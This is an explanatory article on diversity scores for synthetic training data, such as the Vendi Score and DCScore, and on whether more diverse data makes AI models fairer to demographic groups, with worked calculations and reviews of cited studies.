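# Diversity Scores for Synthetic Data and Demographic Bias

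## The claim that diverse synthetic data prevents bias

Synthetic data are records, such as texts, images or table rows, that a model or simulation generates. Developers use them to train and test AI systems. Researchers measure how varied a synthetic dataset is with a diversity score, a single number that rises as the dataset's records differ more from one another. Some researchers who design or compare these scores also write that diverse data makes AI systems fairer to demographic groups, meaning people who share an attribute such as sex, age group, ethnicity or region. They mostly make this claim in passing, in the opening or closing paragraphs of papers about measurement.

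### How developers make synthetic data

By the 1970s, researchers were simulating data to make up for scarce records, according to *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 29 interviews with AI practitioners and responsible-AI experts in the United States. Synthetic data is now easier to produce because a developer can use an off-the-shelf large generative model, with no special tool and little knowledge of the field the data describes.

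A common way to make synthetic data is to prompt a language model. *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the prompts by what the developer supplies. The developer can give the model a film review and ask for its sentiment, give it the label "positive" and ask for a matching review, or show it a few labelled reviews and ask for more. The model writes each text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a list of candidates weighted by probability.

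An image generator turns random numbers into a picture, usually guided by a written description. New random numbers give a new picture. The generator fills in whatever the description leaves open, such as the age or skin colour of "a nurse at work", based on patterns in its training pictures.

To make synthetic tables, a developer fits a model to real individual records. The model learns the joint distribution of the columns, such as how age, sex, diagnosis and outcome occur together, and the developer samples new rows from it (Pilgram and El Emam, 2025, *Practical Applications of Synthetic Data Generation*). The new rows can replace the real ones, which helps with privacy, or be combined with them in a hybrid dataset.

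Developers hope to repair unfair datasets with the hybrid kind. Suppose a hospital's table holds 900 men and 100 women. The developer can have the fitted model generate only rows for women, or let it sample freely and discard the rows for men, until the table has 800 more rows for women. Pilgram and El Emam call this de-biasing. Kapania and colleagues note that the idea was especially popular in face recognition, where collecting varied photographs is hard. *Fairness in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and Zhang, 2024) cites two face datasets that show the need for it, with light-skinned people making up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other.

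Some evidence suggests that adding synthetic records for a specific group can reduce bias. Pilgram and El Emam report an experiment by Juwara and colleagues (2024), who introduced bias into four health datasets and then tried to undo it with synthetic records. The synthetic records preserved the quality of predictions for minority groups when the bias was low to medium, but not consistently when it was high. This method doesn't require a diversity score. Pilgram and El Emam assign fairness metrics to de-biasing and diversity metrics to augmentation, which aims to improve predictions from a small sample.

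### The published statements

In a 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhu and colleagues introduced DCScore, which measures a dataset's diversity by how well a classifier could tell each record from all the others. In the paper's impact statement, they write that by promoting diversity their method "can help prevent the perpetuation of existing biases". They also call diversity in datasets crucial for AI systems that perform well across demographic groups. The second claim is stronger because it makes diversity nearly necessary rather than sometimes helpful, but neither claim implies that diversity is sufficient. The experiments include models trained on more and less diverse text, but Zhu and colleagues report only overall accuracy for them, with no breakdown by group.

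Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) make the more recent statement in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, an October 2026 comparison of 21 diversity measures. Their first paragraph lists the benefits of diverse data, including fairness and inclusiveness, a counterweight to English- and Western-centred data, and less toxic and biased output. They test whether each measure ranks datasets in the right order, but leave to future work whether differences in score meaningfully affect trained models. Their support for the fairness benefits therefore comes only from the five works they cite.

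### What "bias" and "fairness" mean here

A dataset is biased when it differs systematically from what it should contain for its purpose. For example, a hospital's records are biased if 10% of the patients in them are women when half of the hospital's patients are women. A dataset can also be biased when it includes each group in the right proportion, as in a text collection with 500 men and 500 women in which all 50 programmers are men. A model is biased when it treats groups differently in a systematic and unjustified way. If it recommends 50 of 100 CVs under men's names and 40 of the same 100 under women's names, it is biased regardless of its training data.

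Researchers measure the second kind in several ways, which can give different results for the same model, as a hypothetical example shows. A model screens 100 men, 60 of whom have a disease, and 100 women, 30 of whom have it. In both groups, it flags 80% of the ill and 10% of the healthy.

- The error gap is the difference in error rate between groups, measured on real people's data. The model misses 12 ill men and wrongly flags 4 healthy ones, 16 errors in all; for women the figures are 6 and 7, or 13 errors. The gap is 3 percentage points.
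- Worst-group error is the error rate of the group the model serves worst, here 16%.
- Demographic parity, or statistical parity, requires the model to give the positive result to the same share of each group. It flags 52 men and 31 women, so it misses parity by 21 points.
- Equalized odds requires equal true-positive rates and equal false-positive rates. Both groups have 80% and 10%, so the model meets it exactly.

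Which of these counts as fair depends on the case. Pilgram and El Emam warn that measures such as the parity difference are misleading when used alone, because they are based on the assumption that the true difference between groups is zero, and many diseases are more common in one sex. A developer can close the error gap by making the model worse for the better-served group (errors of 10% and 20% become 20% and 20%), which is a reason to read it alongside worst-group error. When a model writes free text, there may be no right answer to count errors against. Chu and colleagues describe substitutes, such as checking whether the model's internal representation of "doctor" is closer to male words than to female ones.

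Real gaps between groups can be large. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) tested a parser, which works out the grammatical structure of sentences, on tweets. Its accuracy was 80.4% on tweets in language associated with white users and 64.0% on tweets in African-American English, an error gap of 16.4 points and a worst-group error of 36%.

### What the cited works tested

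On fairness and inclusiveness, Su and colleagues cite a follow-up to that study, *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English* (Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor, 2018). Blodgett and colleagues annotated 250 tweets in each variety by hand and looked for ways to improve parsers trained mostly on standard English. They tried adding word embeddings (numerical representations of words) learned from 60.8 million tweets. They also tried adding synthetic data, made by rules that inserted hashtags and emoji into ordinary training sentences, deleted forms of "to be", or changed "going to" into "finna". The table gives the percentage of words that each parser attached to the right word with the right label.

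| Parser | Training | African-American English | Mainstream English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDPipe, own word tagger | Standard text | 43.0 | 57.0 | 14.0 |
| | + tweet embeddings | 45.5 | 61.2 | 15.7 |
| | + embeddings and synthetic data | 50.7 | 66.2 | 15.5 |
| UDPipe, Twitter word tagger | Standard text | 50.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| | + tweet embeddings | 54.1 | 62.5 | 8.4 |
| | + embeddings and synthetic data | 59.9 | 68.1 | 8.2 |
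| Deep Biaffine, Twitter word tagger | Standard text and embeddings | 56.1 | 67.7 | 11.6 |
| | Tweet embeddings instead | 58.7 | 66.7 | 8.0 |
| | + synthetic data | 59.9 | 70.8 | 10.9 |

With both the tweet embeddings and the synthetic sentences added, every parser improved for both groups. The gap between the groups widened for UDPipe because of the embeddings; the synthetic sentences narrowed it by 0.2 points, which is negligible with 250 tweets per group. For Deep Biaffine, the embeddings narrowed the gap and the synthetic sentences widened it again by 2.9 points. Changing the tagger, the component that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, shrank the gap more than either addition. Blodgett and colleagues called the widening for UDPipe surprising and suspected that the parser still could not handle the grammar of African-American English. They argue in their introduction that tools with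 wider linguistic coverage would support equitable analysis, so the citation fits their motive better than their results. They did not compute a diversity score.

Su and colleagues cite *MINION* (Pouran Ben Veyseh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) in arguing against the dominance of English. Hired annotators marked more than 50,000 mentions of events in Wikipedia articles in eight languages. The data are human rather than synthetic, and the groups compared are languages rather than demographic groups. Models trained and tested separately in each language were mostly less accurate outside English. On F1, which combines missed and false detections, one standard model scored 78.5 in English and 64.1 in Turkish. The number of examples does not explain the whole pattern, since Korean, with a third as many annotated passages as Turkish, scored 76.8. *MINION* does not test whether more varied data would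 remove the shortfall.

The citation for toxic output is less relevant to the claim. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave language models 100,000 sentence openings and measured how often the continuations were toxic. They then trained one model, GPT-2, further on text selected for being non-toxic. With harmless openings, its chance of producing something toxic at least once in 25 attempts fell from 48% to 23%, but this improvement came from narrowing the training text. Gehman and colleagues also point out that automatic detectors overrate the toxicity of text that is in African-American English or mentions minority identities, so a filter built on such a detector could remove text by or about some of the people whom diverse data should include.

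Chu and colleagues' survey reports no experiment of its own. The closest method it covers is counterfactual data augmentation, in which a developer balances a text collection by swapping group terms, so that some copies of "Men are excellent programmers" become "Women are excellent programmers". This method addresses bias directly, but it does so by improving the balance between groups. Overall variety may hardly change, because the new sentence differs from the old by one word. The survey also cites researchers who found that some swapped sentences can make fairness worse and therefore pruned them. The remaining citation, *SafeText* (2026) by Agarwal, Bera and De, presents a method for detecting and mitigating toxicity and bias in text.

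### Why the claim is plausible, and what it needs

The claim has little cited support, but it could still be correct. One mechanism that would connect diversity scores to missing groups starts with generators producing repetitive output.

A language model's temperature setting changes how it samples tokens. At temperature *t*, the model draws tokens in proportion to their learned probabilities raised to the power 1/*t*, so temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model has learned to continue a sentence about a doctor with "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30%, then at temperature 0.5 the weights become 0.49 and 0.09, and "she" drops to 16%. At 0.2 it drops to about 1%. Lowering the temperature also makes the whole dataset more repetitive. In one of Zhu and colleagues' experiments, DCScore was about 2,082 for texts generated at temperature 1.2 and about 482 at 0.2. These scores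 are effective numbers, meaning how many equally common, wholly dissimilar items would be as diverse as the dataset.

Other faults have a similar result. One practitioner told Kapania and colleagues about a pipeline that was meant to produce prompts reflecting many social and cultural identities, but its output was all about tacos. A single example that mentioned Mexican food had overridden the other instructions. Image generators can undergo mode collapse, producing only a few kinds of picture.

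In the most plausible version of the claim, low diversity is a symptom of a generator repeating its most common outputs. Such a generator loses rare outputs first, and these often include records from small groups. A falling diversity score would reveal the repetition without group labels, which is a considerable advantage when labels are missing or sensitive.

To get from there to the prevention of bias takes five premises.

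1. The score measures variety. A higher number has to mean that the records differ more in respects that matter, and not only in wording or length. This depends heavily on the similarity function, the rule that says how alike two records are, which researchers usually compute from embeddings.

2. More variety brings better inclusion of groups. Reviews can differ in topic and photographs in lighting while the people in them stay much the same. The word "diversity" makes this step easy to miss. Kapania and colleagues' interviewees wanted data that captured a range of scenarios and demographic characteristics, but in practice they often fell back on counting non-redundant examples. One described calling the generator a thousand times and asking how many outputs were repeats.

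3. Included groups are depicted with variety and accuracy. Eight hundred added rows for women help little if they are near-copies of one woman, or if they give women the symptoms of men. Many of the practitioners in the same interviews said that synthetic data failed to depict smaller populations accurately, and one knew of no clear indicator for checking.

4. Models trained on such data then err more equally. The error gap has to narrow, and not because the better-served group loses accuracy. Better results for everyone are not enough for this premise, as the parsers show.

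5. People are harmed less. Error rates on a test set are a proxy measure, a quantity that stands in for the outcome one cares about, and how well they stand in depends on the use. Blodgett and colleagues give the example of opinion analysis, where equal accuracy may be worth having even at a lower level, because a tool that reads one dialect badly under-counts the opinions of the people who write in it. If the test cases are themselves synthetic, there is a further difficulty, which one of the experts in Kapania and colleagues' study raised: where such cases reflect minority groups poorly, good results can give false confidence in the system.

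## What a diversity score measures

The claim's first premise is that a higher score means the records differ more in ways that matter. But records can differ in several ways, and most scores combine these into one number.

### Variety, balance and disparity

In 2007, Andy Stirling, who studies science and technology policy, split diversity into three components: variety, balance and disparity. Many researchers now use his division. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) defines the components in much the same way. A collection of 100 film reviews can illustrate each one.

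- Variety is the number of types present. Reviews of four genres have more variety than reviews of two.
- Balance is how evenly the records spread over the types. Fifty comedies and 50 horror films are more balanced than 90 and 10.
- Disparity is how much the types differ from one another. Comedy and horror are more disparate than romantic comedy and slapstick.

Van Dam holds that diversity rises when variety, balance or disparity rises, so a proper measure should account for all three. This doesn't settle, for example, how much extra balance should make up for a loss of variety. Every formula builds in some such trade-off, and few users know what it is.

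### The Vendi Score

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2023) takes its approach from ecology, where researchers express a habitat's diversity as an effective number of species. Friedman and Dieng use "diversity" to mean variety in whatever attributes the user chooses, and they note that other researchers reserve the word for the representation of attributes such as gender and race. Under their definition, the Vendi Score measures representation only if the user supplies a similarity function that captures it.

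Suppose a dataset contains two identical comedy reviews and two identical horror reviews, and the comedy reviews have nothing in common with the horror reviews.

1. Fill in a similarity matrix *K*, a table with one row and one column per record. Every record has a similarity of 1 with itself.

| | Comedy A | Comedy B | Horror A | Horror B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Comedy B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
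| Horror A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Horror B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

2. Divide every entry by the number of records, here 4, and find the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a pattern without otherwise changing it. Multiplying this matrix by the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), which picks out the comedies, gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), so one eigenvalue is 0.5. The horror pattern gives another 0.5, and the remaining two are 0. The eigenvalues always add up to 1, so they behave like shares.

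3. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues, a measure of how evenly they spread: −Σ *λ* log *λ*, where *λ* stands for each eigenvalue in turn. Here it is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2.

4. Take the exponential, which turns the logarithm back into a count. The score is 2.00, the effective number of dissimilar reviews.

With 90 comedy reviews and 10 horror reviews, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.325 and the score is 1.38. There are still two genres, but horror adds only 0.38 to the score because it is rare.

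Real texts are partly similar to each other. If two genres are equally common and have a similarity of *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. At *s* = 0.8 they are again 0.9 and 0.1, which gives the same score of 1.38. So a lopsided collection of two very different genres and an even collection of two similar ones can get the same score, and a developer can't tell from the score alone which one they have.

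Using eigenvalues gives the Vendi Score an advantage over the simplest kind of score, the average distance between pairs of records. Friedman and Dieng illustrate this with coloured shapes, where sharing a colour adds 0.5 to the similarity of two objects and sharing a shape also adds 0.5. Two blue diamonds and two yellow squares have an average dissimilarity of 0.67. A blue diamond, a blue square, a yellow diamond and a yellow square have the same average, even though all four objects are different. The Vendi Score is 2.00 for the first set and 2.83 for the second.

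Friedman and Dieng also prove a rule for datasets made of parts that are completely dissimilar from each other. The dataset's score is the effective number of parts, multiplied by each part's score raised to the power of its share of the data. Suppose a dataset contains sports reports with a Vendi Score of 100 and identical weather reports with a score of 1. With an even split, the dataset scores 2.00 × 100^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 20. With 90% sports reports, it scores 1.38 × 100^0.9 × 1^0.1 = 87. The less balanced dataset scores more than four times as high because the variety within the larger part outweighs the loss of balance.

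### How much a rare item counts

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) extends the score to a family with an adjustable order, *q*. The score of order *q* is (Σ *λ^q*)^(1/(1−*q*)), and the original Vendi Score is the limit as *q* approaches 1. Low orders give rare items more weight, and at infinite order the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue. The table gives the scores for two completely dissimilar types.

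| Order *q* | Split 50/50 | Split 90/10 | Split 99/1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 1 (Vendi Score) | 2.00 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Infinite | 2.00 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

At order 1, losing a type that makes up 1% of the data lowers the score by 0.06, which ordinary variation between datasets could easily hide. Pasarkar and Dieng found the same weakness in a test with coloured shapes, where the original score stayed at about 3 when they added a rare fourth class. They recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates.

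A low order also has a drawback. At order 0, the score is the number of eigenvalues above zero, and since no two real texts are quite alike, almost any variation adds to it. Choosing an order, even by accepting the default, means judging how much rare items should matter.

### DCScore

DCScore, the classifier-based score of Zhu and colleagues, starts from the same kind of similarity matrix. It then applies a softmax to each row, which means taking the exponential of every entry and dividing by the row's total, so that the row becomes a set of probabilities:

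*P*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*K*(*i*, *j*)/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*K*(*i*, *k*)/*τ*)

Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that a classifier takes record *i* for record *j*. The diagonal entries are the probabilities of recognising each record as itself, and DCScore is their sum, which mathematicians call the trace of the matrix. The constant *τ* sets how sharply the classifier separates similar records. (Zhu and colleagues call it a temperature, but it has nothing to do with the temperature at which a language model samples text.)

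Two completely different records should score 2. With *τ* = 1, and a similarity of 1 between each record and itself and 0 between the two records, the probability of classifying each record as itself is 2.718/(2.718 + 1) = 0.73, so the score is 1.46. With *τ* = 0.1, the score rounds to 2.00. In an earlier version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues prove only that the score approaches the number of records, assuming the classifier recognises each one with certainty.

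When all *n* records are equally unlike one another, DCScore is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*^−*g*), where *g* is the gap between a record's similarity to itself and its similarity to any other record, divided by *τ*. For 6,000 records, the score is 2.7 when *g* is 1, about 145 when *g* is 5, about 4,716 when *g* is 10 and about 5,989 when *g* is 15. Multiplying all the embeddings by a constant greater than 1 or shrinking *τ* can produce this increase without any change to the records.

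The gap also determines whether balance affects the score. With 90 identical comedy reviews, 10 identical horror reviews and a large gap, each comedy review's probability is 1/90 and each horror review's is 1/10. Each genre therefore adds 1 to the sum, and DCScore is 2.00, the same as for an even split. When *g* is 1, the even split scores 1.46 and the uneven one 1.19.

### Two counts of one dataset

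Zhu and colleagues computed both scores for three synthetic datasets of 6,000 texts each. The datasets were synthetic versions of SST2 (sentences from film reviews), Yelp (customer reviews) and AG News. A language model wrote the texts using AttrPrompt, a method that varies the attributes requested in the prompt.

| Synthetic version of | DCScore | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 5,937 | 11.3 |
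| Yelp | 5,940 | 8.2 |
| AG News | 5,998 | 40.7 |

On SST2, the scores differ by a factor of about 525, although both are supposed to be effective numbers of texts. Zhu and colleagues think the lower figures suggest that the Vendi Score underestimates diversity. Their experiment can't show this, because nobody knows the true effective number of texts in these datasets, or whether a true number exists.

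The formulas explain the difference well enough. A DCScore of 5,937 out of 6,000 corresponds to a gap of about 13. If *τ* was 1, as in the other experiments, the similarities must have been on a much larger scale than cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings and never exceeds 1. On that scale the classifier identifies almost every text correctly, so the score is close to the number of texts in the file.

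The Vendi Score is low because embeddings of texts of the same kind tend to be similar. If every pair of the 6,000 texts had a similarity of 0.78, the score would be about 11.5; at 0.5, it would be about 155. The embedding size also limits the score when similarity is the cosine or inner product of embeddings, because the similarity matrix cannot have more non-zero eigenvalues than an embedding has dimensions. With 384 dimensions, a common size, the score cannot exceed 384 for any number of texts.

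DCScore and the Vendi Score are effective numbers, which have meaning only relative to a similarity function, unlike a count of reviews or species. The two scores also rank the datasets differently, with Yelp just above SST2 under DCScore and below it under the Vendi Score.

### What the axioms guarantee

Designers often defend diversity scores with axioms, which are rules that any reasonable measure should obey. Zhu and colleagues use four axioms from ecology.

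- Effective number: a dataset of identical records scores 1, and a dataset of *n* wholly dissimilar records scores *n*.
- Identical samples: merging a dataset with an exact copy of itself leaves the score unchanged.
- Symmetry: the order of the records makes no difference.
- Monotonicity: the score falls when records become more similar.

DCScore satisfies the effective-number axiom only in the limit of a large gap. It satisfies the identical-samples axiom exactly, and both DCScore and the Vendi Score barely changed when Zhu and colleagues added up to 6,000 duplicates to the SST2 texts. They chose the duplicates at random, but a repetitive generator favours certain outputs, and adding many copies of one text would lower the Vendi Score.

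The Vendi Score of order 1 can violate monotonicity, the requirement that the score fall when items become more alike. Friedman and Dieng do not include monotonicity among the properties they prove, but Pasarkar and Dieng list it among the axioms they attribute to the whole Vendi family. In one counterexample, a comedy review and a horror review have a similarity of 0, and a review of a comedy-horror film has a similarity of 0.7 with each, which gives a score of 1.93. Raising the similarity between the first two reviews to 0.4 and leaving the rest alone increases the score to 2.06. At first the third review is almost a blend of the other two, so it adds very little, but once those two are more alike, they account for less of the third. The order 2 score does not have this problem as long as no similarity is negative, because it is *n*² divided by the sum of the squared similarities.

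*Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2025) proposes a shorter list of axioms, stated in terms of distances. The first is strict monotonicity, which means that any increase in a distance must raise the score. The second is uniqueness, which *Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) restates as the requirement that replacing one of two identical records with a record unlike all the others must raise the score. The third is continuity, which means that tiny changes in the distances never make the score jump.

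Average distance fails the uniqueness axiom. If four records lie on a line from 0 to 1, with two at each end, the average distance between pairs is 0.67. Moving one of the records at 0 to one third of the way along, where it no longer duplicates another record, lowers the average to 0.61. A developer who maximised this score would end up with two groups of identical records. Mironov and Prokhorenkova report that a dataset's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its records, can also reach its maximum on a set of duplicates like this.

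These axioms conflict with the idea that diversity includes balance. A dataset might contain two identical comedy reviews and two identical horror reviews. If one comedy review is replaced with a near-copy of the horror reviews, the uniqueness axiom requires the score to rise. By continuity, the score cannot fall below its starting value when the last small difference disappears. One comedy and three horror reviews must therefore score at least as high as two of each. The same argument in reverse shows that two of each must score at least as high as one and three, so the scores are equal. Any score that obeys both axioms is therefore unaffected by balance among exact copies. The Vendi Score is 2.00 for the even split and 1.75 for the uneven one, so it violates the uniqueness axiom. The Vendi Score is probably the better choice here for anyone who cares whether a type makes up 50% or 25% of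 a dataset.

### How researchers validate a score

Axioms cannot show that a score agrees with what people mean by diverse text, so designers also compare scores with an outside standard. Zhu and colleagues used the generator's sampling temperature as one standard, counting text generated at a higher temperature as more diverse. They had two sizes of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, write film reviews and story endings at 21 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. They used a rank correlation to check whether DCScore put the datasets in order of temperature. A rank correlation is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Across eight combinations of model, task and prompt, the correlation ranged from 0.98 to just under 1.

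This test is too easy to distinguish a good score from a crude one. Distinct-n, the share of word sequences that are not repeats, reached between 0.97 and 0.99 in the same experiment, even though it does not measure meaning. Raising the temperature changes wording, content and the rate of mistakes together, so a score that tracked any of them would pass. Friedman and Dieng recommend using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality, and the same advice applies here because nonsensical text can also score as diverse.

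The test also measured diversity only among answers to the same prompt. Zhu and colleagues scored ten answers at a time and averaged the scores, so the highest possible score was 10. A generator that gave ten different answers to each prompt would have scored well even if it gave much the same ten to every prompt.

Three people also compared small sets of texts in pairs and said which was more diverse. Each set held five texts written from the same prompt at one of six temperatures. The rank correlation between DCScore and the judges' ordering was between 0.79 and 0.90, depending on the task and prompt. The judges' ordering followed temperature more closely than DCScore did, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. This was partly because many texts opened with the same words, which the judges disregarded but which still affected the embeddings.

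GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, rated the same sets. The correlation between its ratings and DCScore was about 0.9 when the generator's prompt contained no example and about 0.6 when it did. Zhu and colleagues had told GPT-4 to consider richness of vocabulary, variation in sentence structure and range of topics. These are reasonable criteria for prose, but none concerns who appears in the texts or how they are portrayed.

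DCScore also depends on the setting of *τ*. When Zhu and colleagues varied *τ* between 0.0001 and 10, low values weakened the score's correlation with temperature and sometimes made it negative. This fits the formula, because when *τ* is very small, the classifier recognises every text that is not an exact copy. The score then approaches a count of records and can no longer separate varied datasets from repetitive ones.

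### The benchmark of 21 measures

A better test changes one component of diversity at a time, and Su and colleagues built one to compare 21 measures. For each of the three components, they made a series of five datasets of 10,000 records each, in which that component rises and the other two stay fixed. They repeated each series with five random seeds.

For variety, the number of categories increases from 10 to 50. For balance, the datasets range from one where a single category holds half the records to one where all 50 categories are the same size. For disparity, the 50 categories belong to 10 broad families in the first dataset and 50 in the last. The measures use only embeddings, with no category labels. Su and colleagues computed the rank correlation between each measure and the known order of the datasets.

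The test used simulated points, where everything could be controlled, and sentences from English Wikipedia, with article topics as categories. On the simulated points, which were meant to be easy, six distinct measures, including the Vendi Score and DCScore, reached a correlation of at least 0.9 on all three components with little variation between seeds. Most measures did not meet that standard on the simulated points, and none met it on the Wikipedia sentences.

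Graph Entropy was the best measure overall on real text, with an average correlation of 0.88. It computes how evenly each record's distances to all the others are spread. The Vendi Score averaged 0.77. Average pairwise distance is the most widely used of the 21 measures, but its correlation on real text was roughly half what it was on simulated points, and Su and colleagues advise against using it.

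No measure responded to only one component, so a rise in any of these scores could come from more types, a more even spread or less similar types. Disparity was the hardest component to detect. One measure, based on the volume that the embeddings span, ranked disparity perfectly on simulated points but had a correlation of only 0.24 on Wikipedia.

The choice of embedding model also affected the results. Graph Entropy's correlation on disparity was 0.80 with one model and 0.50 with another, though both models represent meaning. With a model designed to represent writing style, the measures correctly stopped detecting differences in topic. Su and colleagues recommend checking that an embedding captures the kind of diversity one wants to measure. This condition is hard to meet for the bias claim, since an embedding that separates comedy from horror well may represent the people in the reviews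 poorly.

Some of the difficulty on Wikipedia may come from the test itself. When one of the researchers read 750 of the sentences, 17.9% did not support their assigned topic. The error rate was similar across levels, so the errors probably lowered the correlations without reversing any order. A more serious limit is that the benchmark changes only one component at a time, in large steps such as from 10 topics to 20, while two real datasets usually differ in all three components by unknown amounts.

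### Metrics that compare synthetic data with real data

The scores described so far use only the dataset being scored. Other metrics compare synthetic records with real ones and estimate how much of the real distribution the synthetic data covers. These metrics have problems too, although they seem closer to what a developer worried about missing groups would want.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, collected failures that earlier researchers reported and turned them into simple tests with known right answers. In one test, the synthetic data gradually loses nine of the ten clusters in the real data. They applied the tests to six diversity metrics and six realism metrics. The two most successful metrics met 13 of the 30 pass criteria for diversity. They did not test the Vendi Score or DCScore, so their results are not direct evidence about either.

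Two of the failures matter most for the bias claim. In one test, the real data has two clusters and the synthetic data is a single wide cloud covering both. None of the six diversity metrics behaved as it should across the variations of this test. In another, the real and synthetic data differ greatly in one dimension and are identical in many others. None of the six metrics registered the difference properly, and Räisä and colleagues suspect that the matching dimensions obscure it when a metric adds up distances. Demographic differences may well be like this, appearing in only a few features of a record that has hundreds of unrelated ones.

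Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these metrics can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. A value of 0.5 can be the best attainable result in one setting and a sign of bad data in another. They add that the size of the real dataset affects every metric, in many cases even when the dataset has around 10,000 records.

### What a score can be trusted to rank

A diversity score is most reliable for comparing datasets of the same size and kind, with the same embedding model and settings, when the difference between them is large. For example, it works well for checking whether a new prompt has made a generator much more repetitive. The datasets have to be the same size because several of the 21 measures, including Graph Entropy, are sums that grow with the number of records.

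The evidence is weaker when one dataset has more types and the other is better balanced, since the ranking then depends on how the formula weighs the number of types against balance. It is weaker still for small differences, such as the three points out of 6,000 that separate Yelp from SST2 on DCScore. A threshold such as "at least 500 effective records" has no fixed meaning unless the similarity function, the order or *τ*, and the number of records are also specified.

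A developer can test a score before relying on it by removing a known part of the dataset, replacing it with more of what remains, and checking that the score falls noticeably. Räisä and colleagues also suggest computing several metrics, when more than one suits the purpose, to see whether they lead to the same conclusion. If the metrics disagree, the developer has to decide which component of diversity matters for the task.

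## What it means for a dataset to include groups fairly

The claim's second premise is that more variety makes a dataset include groups better. Testing this requires a standard for good inclusion, but researchers use several conflicting standards and often use the word "representative" for all of them.

### The meanings of "representative"

In 1979 and 1980 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller published four papers on the phrase "representative sample". *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) summarises the meanings they found. Some writers used the phrase as praise, without justification. Others meant that the selection had not favoured particular people, that the sample was a miniature of the population, that it held typical or ideal cases, or that it covered the population's whole range. Scientific writers also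 used it as a placeholder for a sampling method they specified later, the use Kruskal and Mosteller recommended.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard then read 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two machine-learning conferences in 2021. Of these, 93 appealed to coverage and 25 to the miniature, with some appealing to both. Twelve called their data representative without giving a reason.

The term "representation bias" is just as ambiguous. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that it can mean either that a sample's proportions are wrong or that a small group gets worse results from a model even though the proportions are right. A developer who corrects the proportions may therefore still have a model that works less well for the small group.

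### Three ideals for one city

Suppose 80% of a city's residents belong to group A, 15% to group B and 5% to group C, and a developer can afford 1,000 records. Three common ideals lead to three different datasets.

| Ideal | A | B | C | Suitable purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares that match the city | 800 | 150 | 50 | Describing the city as a whole |
| Equal shares | 334 | 333 | 333 | Comparing groups |
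| At least 100 from every group | 758 | 142 | 100 | Training a model that has to work for everyone |

Many datasets satisfy a minimum of 100, including the one in the last row and the equal-share dataset. If the minimum were 30, the dataset that matches the city would satisfy it too.

A dataset whose group shares match the population's is suited to estimates about the whole population. If 50% of group A, 30% of group B and 10% of group C use a clinic, the citywide rate is 45%. A dataset with matching shares gives that figure directly, while one with equal shares gives 30%. Developers can correct this by weighting the records, counting each one from A 2.4 times and each one from C 0.15 times, but only if they know the city's true shares. Chasalow and Levy trace the principle to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who in 1934 treated representativeness as a property of the sampling method, so that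 a lopsided sample can still support accurate estimates.

Equal shares work well for comparing groups, including measuring the error gap. If a model's true error rate is 10% in every group, a test with 50 records from group C can estimate that group's rate only to within about 8 percentage points. With 333 records, the margin is about 3 points. Chasalow and Levy describe a proposal that Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji made for this kind of reason. It calls for "user-representative" datasets, in which every subgroup of a system's users has an equal share.

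Setting a minimum number of records per group suits training when data is expensive, because a model needs enough examples of a group to learn what is distinctive about it, and each further example helps less. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) suggest about 30 records per group as a rule of thumb and cite an older survey guideline of 20 to 50. These are starting points, since the number a model needs depends on the task and on how much the group differs from everyone else.

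### What the choice costs

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested the trade-off on US census records. They trained models to predict the incomes of Californians from attributes such as age, sex, race and education, using samples of 31,306 people. One kind of sample matched the state's mix of age, sex and race. Another favoured people whose records had few close neighbours, which fills in the sparse regions of the data.

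The model trained on the matching sample predicted incomes better across California, with a mean squared error of 0.792 against 0.832. The model trained on the sparse-region sample treated white people and Native Americans, who were 0.9% of the data, more alike. A measure of how much the distribution of predictions differed between the two groups fell from 0.240 to 0.164, and a second measure, which accounts for people's real incomes, fell from 0.0017 to 0.0010. Neither measures the gap in error between the groups, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's errors became more equal. The model trained on the sparse-region sample also did better in 41 of the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, whose populations differ from California's.

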